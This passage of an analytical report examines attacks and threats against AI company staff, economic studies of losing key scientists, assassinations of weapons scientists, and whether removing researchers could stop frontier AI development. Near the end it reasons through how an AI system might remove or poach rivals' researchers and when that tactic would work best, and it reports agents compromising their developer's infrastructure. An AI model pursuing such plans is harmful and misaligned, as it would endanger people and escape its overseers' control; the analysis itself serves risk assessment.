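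Moreno-Gama faces federal charges of attempted destruction of property by explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm. California prosecutors have also charged him with attempted murder, and he has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer called the case "a property crime at best" and noted that nobody was hurt, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She later said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). In July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

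*The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that San Francisco police have responded to several other threats against employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to records seen by the Wall Street Journal. Five days after the attack on Altman's house, a man entered Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. Police made no arrest. In the same month, another man, who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name, allegedly posted a threat against employees' children. He seems to have had a personal grievance about a theft, so opposition to AI may not explain every threat to an AI company.

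People outside the industry have been attacked too. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* mentions that someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councilor who had supported a data center. The shooter left a note opposing data centers. The article calls such violence wrong and "completely ineffectual".

The companies have responded by spending more on security, with OpenAI, Anthropic and others paying millions of dollars to protect their executives, according to Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026). Ellis and colleagues add that executives are reconsidering how they talk about their products. The response may also affect peaceful critics. Krištopaitytė reports on one such measure in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (2026). No AI company is known to have delayed a model or lost a research team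 because of the threats.

### How groups that oppose AI development responded

Two groups, Pause AI and Stop AI, have had to explain their connections to the suspects. Pause AI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI and requires its volunteers in the United States to obey the law. The founders of Stop AI belonged to Pause AI until its American leader, Holly Elmore, expelled them for wanting to use civil disobedience, such as blocking OpenAI's doors.

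In November 2025, Stop AI took several steps to prevent violence by one of its members. It expelled him, told the police that he might be a danger to AI developers, and notified security staff at the main AI companies. In a public statement, the group said that he had assaulted another member who refused him access to its money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. Pause AI also condemned the threat.

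Both groups also condemned the attack on Altman's home and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member, Goldman reports. He had posted 34 messages on Pause AI's public chat server over two years. Pause AI said none explicitly called for violence, though in one he wrote that it was "time to actually act". He had asked on Stop AI's public forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI said he stopped posting after somebody told him it would.

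Critics think condemning violence is not enough. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter about fear of AI, told Goldman that constant warnings of imminent extinction can radicalize young and anxious people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks it would be wrong to blame the violence on these groups' existence, and that ignoring their concerns could cause resentment and push some people toward extremes. Experts quoted in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) warn that the industry may contribute too, because describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate.

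Weiss-Blatt's argument is plausible for a few individuals, since both suspects had spent time among people who expected AI to end humanity. But many people have heard the same warnings without attacking anyone, and Moreno-Gama's lawyer blames his illness. The groups may also have given some angry people a nonviolent outlet. Valerie Sizemore, a Stop AI leader, said the attack made nonviolent organizing more important because such work gives people "something other than violence to do".

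### Why individuals leave and fields continue

An attacker can make one scientist's life unbearable, and the scientist can usually end the danger by changing subject, as Ringach did within months. But other laboratories with their own grants could still pursue the same questions. Work can also move abroad. Nikos Logothetis, a leading neuroscientist in Tübingen, Germany, announced in 2015 that he would give up research on monkeys after activists filmed inside his institute and he and his family received threats. In 2020 he said he was moving to a new primate research center in Shanghai.

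Violence gives governments a reason to protect its targets. The British and American laws of 2005 and 2006 restricted tactics that had worked against Huntingdon. American prosecutors have said they will treat the attack on Altman's home as domestic terrorism if the evidence shows it was meant to change public policy. Violence also embarrasses people who share the attackers' aims. In 2006 several hundred people marched in Oxford in favor of animal research, and Prime Minister Tony Blair signed a petition supporting it. After years of mostly peaceful campaigning, Britain had stopped licensing cosmetics tests on animals in 1998, before SHAC existed.

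The strongest evidence against this pattern also comes from Britain, where intimidation helped to end whole projects as well as careers. Breeders of cats and guinea pigs for laboratories closed after long campaigns that included violence. In January 2004 the University of Cambridge abandoned a planned center for research on monkeys, partly because of the cost of protecting it. Later that year, activists stole the remains of a relative of the guinea pig farm's owners from her grave. The theft caused widespread outrage, but the family still announced the next year that it would stop breeding the animals. Three of the activists behind the campaign later received 12-year sentences.

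Huntingdon might also have closed if the government had not provided banking and insurance. Its banks and brokers earned little from one small company and could easily drop it, whereas its staff depended on it for a living. Lawful protest, rising costs and the 1997 documentary contributed to these results along with the violence.

Even these successes did not end the research. Laboratories could still get guinea pigs from other suppliers. Oxford lost the contractor for its animal laboratory in 2004, but resumed building the next year under court protection and opened the laboratory in 2008. If Huntingdon had closed, its customers would probably have taken their tests to competitors such as Covance.

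## What statistical studies show about losing scientists

Nobody can observe how a program that lost a scientist would have done if he had stayed. Economists have partly got around this by comparing thousands of researchers who lost a colleague with similar researchers who did not. Their evidence comes from American medical science, American inventors and German universities rather than weapons programs, but it gives some idea of how much work is lost when a person is gone, and for how long.

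### Coauthors of life scientists who died suddenly

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, while still active in research. It excluded another 136 whose deaths colleagues could have anticipated. On average, the 112 scientists died at 57 and had published 139 papers. Together they had coauthored papers with 5,267 other researchers at American medical schools.

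The economists matched almost all of these coauthors with a coauthor of an eminent scientist who had not died. Each pair was at a similar career stage and had published at a similar rate up to the death. They then subtracted the comparison group's change in output from the affected group's. For example, if the affected coauthors went from 100 papers to 95 while the others went from 100 to 103, the estimated loss would be 8 papers. This removes the effects of aging and of general growth in publishing, which influence both groups.

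After the star's death, the coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. This measure gives more weight to papers in often-cited journals. The drop became statistically clear only after three or four years, perhaps because colleagues were still working through the star's last ideas and research grants typically ran for three to five years. If weapons programs respond as slowly, a killing could at first appear to have no effect on them.

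After a star scientist died, output fell most among people who worked on similar topics and among coauthors of the most cited stars. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that these researchers had lost a source of ideas. Interrupted projects explain little of the drop. On average, the coauthor and the star had last published together nine years before the death, and output did not fall significantly more for close collaborators than for casual ones. The star's connections don't seem to explain it either, because coauthors' output fell no more when the star had ties to the main government funder of medical research.

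### Outsiders who enter the field

A drop in the coauthors' output need not hold back their field, since other people may take up the same questions. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), using 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, some suddenly and others after long illnesses. They used software that groups papers by content to identify each scientist's narrow topics, then compared these with the topics of similar scientists who had not died.

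After the star scientists died, their former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers on these topics, while outsiders published 8.6 percent more. Collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers, so the total rose by about 5 percent, although that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change. Within five years, the extra papers from outsiders fully made up for the collaborators' missing ones. These counts exclude the stars' own papers.

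Many of the newcomers came from other fields. They worked on the topic's central questions but drew on more recent research from elsewhere, and mostly did not build on the star's work. Their additional papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star while he was alive. Fewer of them entered where the star's collaborators formed a tight-knit group or had influence over grants and journals.

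These findings suggest that removing a field's leaders may leave it with better ideas rather than stop it. But a secret weapons program is much harder to enter than a topic in biology. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to "big science", such as particle physics, where the need for expensive equipment concentrates the work in a few large teams. A nuclear weapons program is closer to particle physics in this respect.

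### Inventors who lose a partner

Inventors work in smaller and more stable groups. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, combined American tax and patent records to study 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. They matched each one with a living inventor born in the same year who had applied for the same number of patents. They then compared 14,150 people who had shared a patent with a dead inventor with 13,350 people who had shared one with a living match.

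Eight years after the death, the surviving partners were earning about 4 percent less than they would have otherwise, and their patents, weighted by later citations, were down 15 percent. The economists ruled out trouble at the firm as the real cause by also looking at coworkers who had never invented anything with the person who died.

The losses were largest when the survivor and the inventor who died had worked together a lot, and came mainly from inventions they would have made together. Jaravel and colleagues found that a partnership becomes more valuable as two people gain experience working together. A survivor therefore has to build up that experience again with someone new, even if the new partner is equally talented.

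Among the medical scientists, by contrast, close collaborators did little worse than casual ones, probably because many of the close collaborators ran their own laboratories and had stopped working with the star years earlier. The typical inventor, however, belonged to just one team. A small weapons design group is more like the inventors' teams, especially if its members rely on each other to check their calculations.

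### The German dismissals of 1933

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included university staff. Some science departments lost several of their best people, while others lost nobody. The government dismissed people for their ancestry or politics, not because their departments were in decline, so later differences between departments are probably due largely to the dismissals. During the war, Allied bombing destroyed some university buildings but not others.

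In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) used the dismissals and the bombing to compare the effects of losing people with those of losing buildings and equipment. Losing 10 percent of its scientific talent reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output normally varies), while losing 10 percent of its physical capital reduced it by 0.05. The bombed departments recovered, but the ones that had lost people did not. Waldinger told Clarivate, a research data company, that the dismissals "effectively killed departments, even in the very long run".

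Dismissing stars did the most damage, because stars attract other successful scientists. A department that lost its stars probably had to hire weaker scientists, who then found it harder to recruit good colleagues. This would explain how the damage could outlast the careers of the scientists the government dismissed.

The comparison with bombing applies only partly to nuclear weapons, because university science in the 1930s needed little expensive equipment, while a country cannot make bomb fuel without reactors or enrichment plants. Economists usually recommend investing in people and access to knowledge to make research more productive. *The returns to physical capital* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) traces that advice to studies like these. The advice fits weapon design better than fuel production. A government can also order good scientists to join a weapons program, whereas a university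 has to persuade them.

### How the results fit together

| Loss | What the economists measured | Change | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eminent life scientist dies suddenly | Coauthors' papers, weighted by journal | Down 5 to 8% | No recovery |
| Eminent life scientist dies | Collaborators' papers on the same topics | Down 20.7% | Lasting |
| Eminent life scientist dies | Other people's papers on the same topics | Up 8.6% | Lasting |
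| Inventor dies at 60 or younger | Co-inventors' patents, weighted by citations | Down 15% | After 8 years |
| Government dismisses 10% of a department's talent | Department's output | Down 0.2 standard deviations | Decades |
| Bombs destroy 10% of a department's physical capital | Department's output | Down 0.05 standard deviations | Temporary |

The people closest to a lost researcher produce less for years, but the field recovers because others are free to take up the work. A department recovers less easily because it needs particular people to move there, and after losing several top researchers at once it has little to attract them with. A weapons program would recover as a field does if its government could transfer capable people from elsewhere. If all the capable people were already in the program before the losses, it would struggle to recover, as the German departments did.

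None of the figures measures delay directly. As a rough illustration, a design team that works 15 percent more slowly needs about 28 months for a 24-month job. The four-month delay would not matter if the program's fuel took longer than 28 months to arrive. This calculation leaves out the work the lost person would have done alone, as do the studies of deaths.

Assassination may also do more harm than these natural deaths did, because it can frighten the rest of the laboratory and force the survivors to live under guard. In June 2025 Israel killed several Iranian experts who shared a rare skill, a loss more like the mass dismissals of 1933 than the death of one star scientist.

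### Counts of attacks on weapons scientists

Jordan and Whitlark have collected the most directly relevant data, which cover nearly 100 instances of scientist targeting. The United States and Israel have allegedly carried out the most attacks, and the scientists targeted most often since 1950 worked for Egypt, Iraq or Iran.

The evidence is weaker than the number of cases suggests. The cases come from only nine national programs, so there are at most nine outcomes to compare. The count also combines very different events, such as the capture of German physicists in 1945 and a threatening letter. Jordan and Whitlark say that ten Iranian scientists died in attacks between 2007 and the June 2025 war, twice the number of confirmed killings.

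They have not yet published a full statistical analysis. In June 2025 they were writing a book on the subject, and Jordan's curriculum vitae at Georgia Tech lists their paper "Targeting the Talent" as work in progress. They conclude that the tactic may delay a program but is unlikely to end one, which is consistent with the individual cases. However, other researchers cannot yet check how each incident was classified or whether the result depends on a few doubtful ones.

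In *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation*, the nuclear policy researcher Doreen Horschig examines a broader set of attacks on nuclear programs, including airstrikes, sabotage and cyberattacks. She identifies 70 known operations between 1940 and 2023 and finds a slight upward trend, with 15 in the early 2020s, more than in all of the 1980s. Some of the rise may be due to new methods, such as cyberattacks, and to better reporting of recent incidents. Without the attacks attributed to Israel, the total would be much smaller.

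Horschig's *Replication Data for: Turning a Blind Eye* (2024) describes a related dataset, starting in 1942, in which assassination is the most common method, ahead of airstrikes and sabotage. Drawing on earlier research, Horschig judges that assassinations may delay a program but not stop it, and so have "modest success at best". She also writes that attacks on nuclear programs have worked best when they came well before the program was close to producing a weapon. That may be partly because early programs are more likely to fail anyway.

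### Why attacked programs are hard to compare with others

Governments attack the programs they fear most, which can make even a useful attack look harmful. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten countries are determined to get a bomb and ten others are only mildly interested. Without attacks, six of the determined countries and one of the others would succeed. If enemies attack all ten determined countries and stop one of the six, five of the ten attacked countries still get a bomb, compared with one of the ten left alone. Someone who knew only these totals might conclude that attacks help countries get the bomb, even though they prevented one.

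Studies can also overestimate the effect of attacks. Attackers may prefer programs that are easy to reach, such as those that have poor security or rely on a few foreign experts. Egypt's rocket program was one of these, but it was also failing on its own. If many attacked programs were like Egypt's, the attacks would get credit for failures they did not cause.

The economists largely avoided this problem by studying sudden deaths, which have little to do with how productive the dead person's colleagues were about to become. For weapons scientists, the nearest equivalent would be to compare attacks that killed their target with attacks that narrowly failed, since luck often makes the difference. But there are few such pairs, and they often come from the same program. For example, attacks in the same month killed Majid Shahriari but not Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani, and both men worked for Iran.

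Datasets may also miss secret cases, including the most successful intimidation. If an engineer quietly resigns after an anonymous threat, probably nobody will record the threat as an attack, even though it worked. A government may also keep quiet about a killing to avoid admitting that its security failed. Horschig found that other countries' response to an attack depends on whether the victim's government speaks up, so an attack that both sides keep secret is unlikely to attract much attention from researchers either.

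### Unexplained deaths

Datasets can also include attacks that never happened. Horschig mentions two Iranian scientists at a military research center, Ayoob Entezari and Kamran Aghamolaei, who fell ill and died in May 2022. She first calls the circumstances suspicious and unresolved, but later in the same article refers to the "2022 assassinations of Iranian junior scientists" as part of the upward trend. The deaths may have been murders, but if they were not, counting them exaggerates how often states kill scientists.

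A list of deaths can easily suggest a campaign, as a public alarm in the United States showed in 2026. On 21 April a committee of the House of Representatives wrote to the FBI, NASA and the departments of energy and war about scientists and other staff who had died or disappeared. According to *Coincidence or Campaign?* (2026), a blog post by an engineer, the FBI's director said two days later that the bureau would lead a search for connections. The EurAsian Times (2026) compared the cases to Israel's killing of Iranian nuclear scientists. Minding the Campus' *13 Dead or Missing Tied to Sensitive Research* (2026) called a conspiracy plausible because foreign spies were increasingly interested in American research.

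In *Dead and Missing U.S. Scientists*, written for the intelligence firm Grey Dynamics, Shields reviewed claims that a coordinated campaign was behind the deaths and disappearances of U.S. scientists. By then, the list had grown to at least 14 cases from about four years. She found that the people mostly worked in unrelated fields and had different levels of access to secrets, and that the known circumstances of each case explained it better than a coordinated campaign did. She also concluded that the number of cases was not unusual for a population of this size.

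Her last point is easy to check with invented but realistic figures. Suppose that 100,000 Americans of working age have jobs that could qualify them for the list, and that 2 in every 1,000 die each year. That makes 800 deaths in four years. If one in fifty of those deaths looked strange, there would be 16 names for the list without any conspiracy. The people compiling the list could also choose names from nuclear research, rocketry and even supposed anti-gravity work, which made the population larger still.

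For a fair test, researchers would decide in advance which jobs, years and kinds of death to count, then compare the death rate with that of similar people in other work. The evidence for the confirmed killings in Iran does not depend on such a test, because bombs and gunmen killed people connected to a single national program.

Ali Ehsanian's death is harder to assess. Ehsanian was an Iranian electrical engineer who specialized in artificial intelligence and wireless networks and had worked with Iran's defense ministry during his military service. He died in Nice, France, in the spring of 2026, when Israel was at war with Iran and killing scientists there, so the Mossad was a natural suspect. The Iranian state channel PressTV blamed the agency but gave no details of how he died, according to Ben Ari (2026) in *Mystery surrounds the death in France of Iran's 'AI pionener'*.

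PressTV dated the death to 28 March, while a spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry said it happened in April. The spokesman also linked the case to two other murders of Iranians in France and raised concerns about racism. A racist motive would suggest a different kind of killer. The war is a reason to investigate the death, but it isn't evidence of murder. By June, French police had not confirmed a murder investigation, and nobody had made the cause of death public.

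Researchers could record how strong the evidence of assassination is in each case and repeat their analysis without the doubtful ones. If they count ordinary deaths as assassinations, they will overestimate how common the tactic is. They may also misjudge how well it works, because a scientist's colleagues won't feel threatened by an accidental death unless they believe it was murder.

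## Whether losing researchers could stop AI development

Research fields tend to recover from losing leading researchers, but small closed teams may not. AI development has some features of both. Thousands of people publish methods that anyone can use, but a few companies train the most capable models and keep much of what they learn secret. Attacks and threats against AI company staff have not so far delayed any known model, so the best evidence comes from researchers who left their jobs peacefully.

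### How many people build frontier AI

Nobody publishes a full count of the researchers at frontier AI developers, the companies and laboratories that train the most capable models. The closest available figures measure very different groups.

| Who counts | Number | Place and date |
|---|---|---|
| People who design, train, adapt or deploy AI systems | About 519,000 | United States, March 2026 |
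| Authors of papers at a leading AI conference | 25,677 | Worldwide, 2025 |
| AI researchers and engineers | Over 17,000 | Germany, September 2025 |
| All OpenAI employees | 4,500, with 8,000 planned | 2026 |
| All Anthropic employees | 3,000 to 5,000 | May 2026 |

The largest number comes from *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, a paper by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. The paper leaves out people who only use AI tools in other jobs, so its count is much lower than earlier counts of the AI workforce. But the count includes people who adapt and deploy existing systems, most of whom have probably never worked on a frontier model.

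The conference figure comes from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which treats authors at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, as the field's elite. This group includes many academics who have never worked for a frontier developer and leaves out company researchers whose employers don't let them publish.

*Talent in, Talent out* (Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni, 2026) sorts workers into tiers using their professional profiles. The German figure covers only the top tier, people who directly develop, apply or research advanced machine learning. Germany ranks fourth worldwide for such workers, not counting China, so the global total must be many times larger than the staff of the frontier developers.

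The company figures come from the *AI Talent Benefits & Compensation Guide 2026* by HeroHunt, a recruitment firm, which cites press reports. They cover sales, product and support staff as well as researchers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, warns that such counts aren't comparable between companies. A count for Google may cover only its AI division, while OpenAI's includes support staff whose counterparts at Google work outside that division. Counting job advertisements is no more reliable, because one posting may lead to ten hires or none, according to Epoch AI. "Researcher" is also a loose term, which at OpenAI can mean anyone in the research organization, including managers and people who maintain its computer systems.

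OpenAI and Anthropic together had roughly 7,500 to 9,500 employees in the first half of 2026. If a third of them did research, that would be about 2,500 to 3,200 people. Google, Meta and the leading Chinese companies would add several thousand more, so a reasonable guess for the whole frontier research workforce is 5,000 to 20,000. Iraq's nuclear program employed about 7,000 scientists at its height, but they all worked for one government, whereas AI researchers work for competing companies in several countries.

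### Where they work

The United States and China employ most of the leading AI researchers. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the share of NeurIPS authors working in China rose from 27 percent in 2022 to 41 percent in 2025, while the share in the United States fell from 46 percent to 34 percent. China has gained partly because more of its graduates stay. In 2025, 69 percent of authors with a first degree from China worked there, up from 57 percent in 2022.

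The United States still leads on other measures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) ranks it first in AI talent, although the number of AI specialists moving there has fallen 89 percent since 2017. The two rankings can both be right because they count different people. Pal and colleagues found that Chinese-trained workers' share of the American AI workforce fell from 10.6 to 7.7 percent in a year, but that among NeurIPS authors working in the United States, the share with first degrees from Chinese universities rose between 2022 and 2025.

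Within countries, AI workers cluster in a few metropolitan areas. About one in 300 San Francisco residents is in Pal and colleagues' top tier. Seattle and Amsterdam have somewhat lower concentrations, and Munich and Berlin have about 3,000 top-tier workers each. Bengaluru has over 207,000 AI professionals of all tiers, more than twice as many as any American city, but India's lead is in software and data work. The study excludes China because its source covers few Chinese professionals.

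AI companies are also clustered. Of the 500 most highly valued AI firms, 70 are in San Francisco, 44 in New York, 23 in Beijing and 21 in Palo Alto, according to Site Selection's *Bay Area Bonanza*. A natural disaster or a change in American law could therefore affect several leading developers at once. But neither the United States nor China has a majority of the top researchers, so a loss confined to one country would leave most of them at work.

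### What departures did to AI companies

In late 2020 and early 2021, about a dozen people left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) traces the split to disagreements over safety, including how quickly to release new models. Some of the founders had worked on GPT-3, OpenAI's most capable language model at the time.

After the departures, OpenAI still had its models, its computers and most of its staff, and it released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. It might have finished GPT-4 sooner if nobody had left, but it was still the leading developer. Anthropic launched its model, Claude, on the same day as GPT-4, about two years after the company was founded. In December 2026 a later Claude model had the highest score among publicly available models on the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The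 departures led to a second frontier developer, and the added competition may have sped up the field.

OpenAI came much closer to losing its workforce in November 2023. Its board dismissed the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, though Axios attributes the dispute partly to safety. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Microsoft also had large data centers and a license to use OpenAI's technology. Within five days, the board agreed to reinstate him, and nearly everyone stayed.

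If the staff had left, OpenAI might have stopped being a frontier developer. Its research would probably have resumed at Microsoft after some months of confusion, because Microsoft would have had the people, the computers and the rights to the technology. Killing or imprisoning the same number of people would be different, because nobody could then hire them.

The hiring contest of 2025 moved fewer people but involved far more money. Meta offered some researchers packages worth more than $100 million. Keenable's *OpenAI and Meta account for half of the identified frontier-lab researcher moves* lists 21 reported moves between frontier developers from January 2025 to August 2026. Seven people went from OpenAI to Meta, six of them in July 2025, and three went the other way a month later. The list is based on news reports, so it misses moves that journalists didn't notice, but it gives some idea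 of how knowledge spreads between developers.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, weeks after the largest group had left. The release shows little about the effect of their departure, because most of the work on the model must have been finished by July. Among coauthors of medical scientists who died, a clear drop in output took three or four years to appear, so a similar drop at OpenAI would not be visible yet. Other former employees have started their own companies. Axios describes several that work on areas their founders thought the large developers had neglected, and notes that good ideas are not enough without a great deal of money.

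In June 2026, four researchers reportedly left Google DeepMind, three for Anthropic and one for OpenAI. Some later resignations were protests. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, a researcher left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction. By early October, the person who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports had also quit, according to Digital Market Reports. Neither resignation is known to have delayed a model. By 11 November, Anthropic's newest model had set a record on Epoch AI's capabilities index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*). Resignations over safety may also leave a company with fewer people who would argue for slowing down.

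Governments have driven researchers away too. In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. Departures of scientists of Chinese descent from the United States then rose by 75 percent, according to research that Pal and colleagues cite. More recently the American government added a $100,000 fee to a common work visa, and in a year arrivals of Indian students fell by 46 percent and those of Chinese students by 26 percent. Foreigners make up 67 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions, so over time the country could lose more researchers to visa policy than OpenAI has lost to Meta. Researchers who go home take their skills with them, as Qian Xuesen did.

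All these people were free to keep working, and many left a few at a time. Their departures therefore show that a company can usually replace a small group and that skills spread when people move, but they are weaker evidence of what would happen after a sudden, violent loss.

### Copies and competitors

A secret weapons program can lose its people and its only files at the same time, as Iran may have done in June 2025. AI developers, however, have published many of their basic methods, and a finished AI model is a file consisting mainly of weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model without help from its makers. By contrast, Britain's veterans of Los Alamos knew how the bomb worked and still needed five years to build one.

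Some developers publish their models' weights. Raschka measured how long these open-weight models took to match a score that a model without public weights had already achieved.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
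| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best model available. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar estimate of about four months, based partly on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Both comparisons use publicly available models, so the gap could be longer if companies have better ones that they haven't released.

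With competitors this close, closing one developer would do little to stop the technology. Suppose three developers would reach some new capability in months 12, 15 and 16. If the first lost all its staff and closed, the capability would arrive three months late. If the second closed as well, the delay would be four months. A longer delay would require a loss that slowed all three.

This example assumes that the followers would keep their pace without a leader, which they might not. Followers benefit from knowing that something is possible, as Soviet rocket engineers did after the V-2, and they can study what the leaders release. If the leading companies stopped, the others would have to find out for themselves which expensive ideas were worth trying, and might take a year over work that now takes them three or four months.

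### What developers do not publish

People can't learn how to train the next model from published weights alone. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also publish the training data and code. A few groups do this, including the nonprofits Ai2 and EleutherAI. But Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

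Developers also do not publish much of what they have learned from experience, such as which data to leave out and what to do when a long training run goes wrong. Some of this is in internal documents and code. The rest is the kind of judgment that MacKenzie and Spinardi found among weapons designers. A company that lost most of its experienced staff would have to rebuild that judgment through failed experiments, which can be very expensive for the most advanced models.

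Still, this know-how seems easier to acquire than a weapons designer's. AI researchers can test an idea on a small model within days, whereas a bomb designer could test a design only by exploding it. Several companies in China and the United States have trained models close to the frontier, and many of their employees have never worked for the current leaders. Few people had trained a large language model before 2020, so even a developer's most experienced staff have perhaps seven or eight years of relevant practice.

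Even if every developer stopped training new models, the published ones would remain. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, worked out how to attack six versions of the Firefox web browser for about $1,000 each. Removing researchers would not take such a model away from the people who have already downloaded it.

### Agents and dependence on computing

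AI systems now do part of the research themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's research organization used 3.1 AI agent workdays for every human workday. An agent workday is eight hours of running time, which may produce much more or much less than a person does in eight hours.

A better measure is how often the agents succeed. OpenAI's November sequel, subtitled "The jagged frontier", found that agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at about three-quarters of the more complex programming tasks. People still choose the company's research priorities and decide which results to pursue. In the six months before the September report, they also had to step in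 at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

Agents could nevertheless shorten the time needed to replace a lost researcher. OpenAI's research teams held office hours where colleagues could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents got better at solving such problems, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Newcomers can now get some help from agents that only experienced colleagues used to provide. People who use agents also tend to put more of their knowledge in writing, because they have to describe a task before an agent can do it. Both effects make a program depend less on tacit knowledge.

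Automation makes AI development less dependent on people but more dependent on computing. Each additional agent needs computer time, as do the experiments it proposes. OpenAI expects computing to matter more as other obstacles shrink. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock market listing documents, Anthropic's plan depends on having AI improve AI, and the company has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing.

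OpenAI saw the effect of this dependence in July 2026, when it found that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service that ran its training, and the computing used for reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, fell sharply. No resignation from the company is known to have had such an immediate effect. In August, new security rules cut computer use for OpenAI's most advanced line of models by a further 59 percent in a week, but researchers moved to other models, and the increase there made up for about 85 percent of the fall.

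### An AI that removes its rivals' researchers

An AI system might try to stop rival projects by removing the people who work on them, perhaps because its developer had told it to stay ahead or because it expected a rival system to interfere with its own goals. No AI is known to have attempted this. The AI would have to assume that its rivals still depended on particular people, that it could identify them, that its own project would keep running, and that nobody would discover the cause in time to respond.

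The first two assumptions are doubtful because lost researchers can be replaced. Companies in the United States alone advertised about 331,000 AI development jobs in 2025, according to CSET, so there is a large pool of people with related skills. Most could not take over a frontier researcher's work immediately. But if one company were attacked, its competitors could continue from a position level with it or a few months behind, and an attack on all of them would have to reach thousands of people in several countries. Tobey objected to the killings in Iran on the grounds that an attacker must predict whose skills a program will need. That objection is stronger for AI because AI research changes much faster than bomb design.

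An AI might be better than an intelligence agency at working out who knows what, and it could act in many places at once. Simultaneous losses would be harder to replace, as in Iran in June 2025. An AI's campaign would therefore be more serious than one by a few human attackers, but it would still have to continue for years to prevent recovery, because universities would keep training new researchers.

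The AI would also be exposed to retaliation. Israel had an army and air defenses to protect it when it attacked Iranian scientists, but an AI would depend on data centers that people own and maintain and that use a great deal of electricity. If a rival government traced the attacks to a particular system, it could demand that the host country shut the system down. It might also blame the host country, and a private company's AI could then bring two nuclear powers close to war. The host government would have its own reasons to act against the AI, since it might attack that country's citizens next.

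Other governments would probably respond before they were sure who was responsible. They could give researchers guards, move the work to military sites and put more money into it, as Saddam Hussein did after the bombing of Osirak. Projects that now publish some of their results would become secret. Governments might instead agree to suspend advanced AI development everywhere, which would stop the attacking AI's project along with its rivals.

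The plan has a better chance if the AI avoids violence. A system with access to money could pay researchers to change jobs, and one that was good at persuasion could talk them into leaving. Governments might not notice, since researchers often leave AI companies. But researchers who leave can take their knowledge to a rival or start one, as former OpenAI staff did when they founded Anthropic.

The tactic would help an AI most while its own project could run without people and its rivals still needed theirs. That period might be short if competitors were only months apart. Once the rivals had automated their research too, losing people would hardly slow them, and the AI would have more reason to interfere with their computers. A system years ahead of its rivals might be able to remove people without being caught, but it would have little need to, because the rivals could not catch up. Past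 campaigns against scientists offer little evidence about that case, since humans with limited knowledge and resources carried out all of them.

### The debate about sabotage between states

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it saw that the project was about to give the rival overwhelming power. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. They think the threat of sabotage already exists and could keep any country from rushing ahead alone.

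Hendrycks and his coauthors describe measures that escalate from espionage to covert interference with training, open cyberattacks and, at the extreme, physical attacks on data centers, which they think would probably be unnecessary. These measures mainly target machines rather than researchers. This fits the evidence on Iran, where Stuxnet disrupted enrichment more visibly than the early killings did. The paper also recommends that governments agree on which attacks are more serious than others, and build data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

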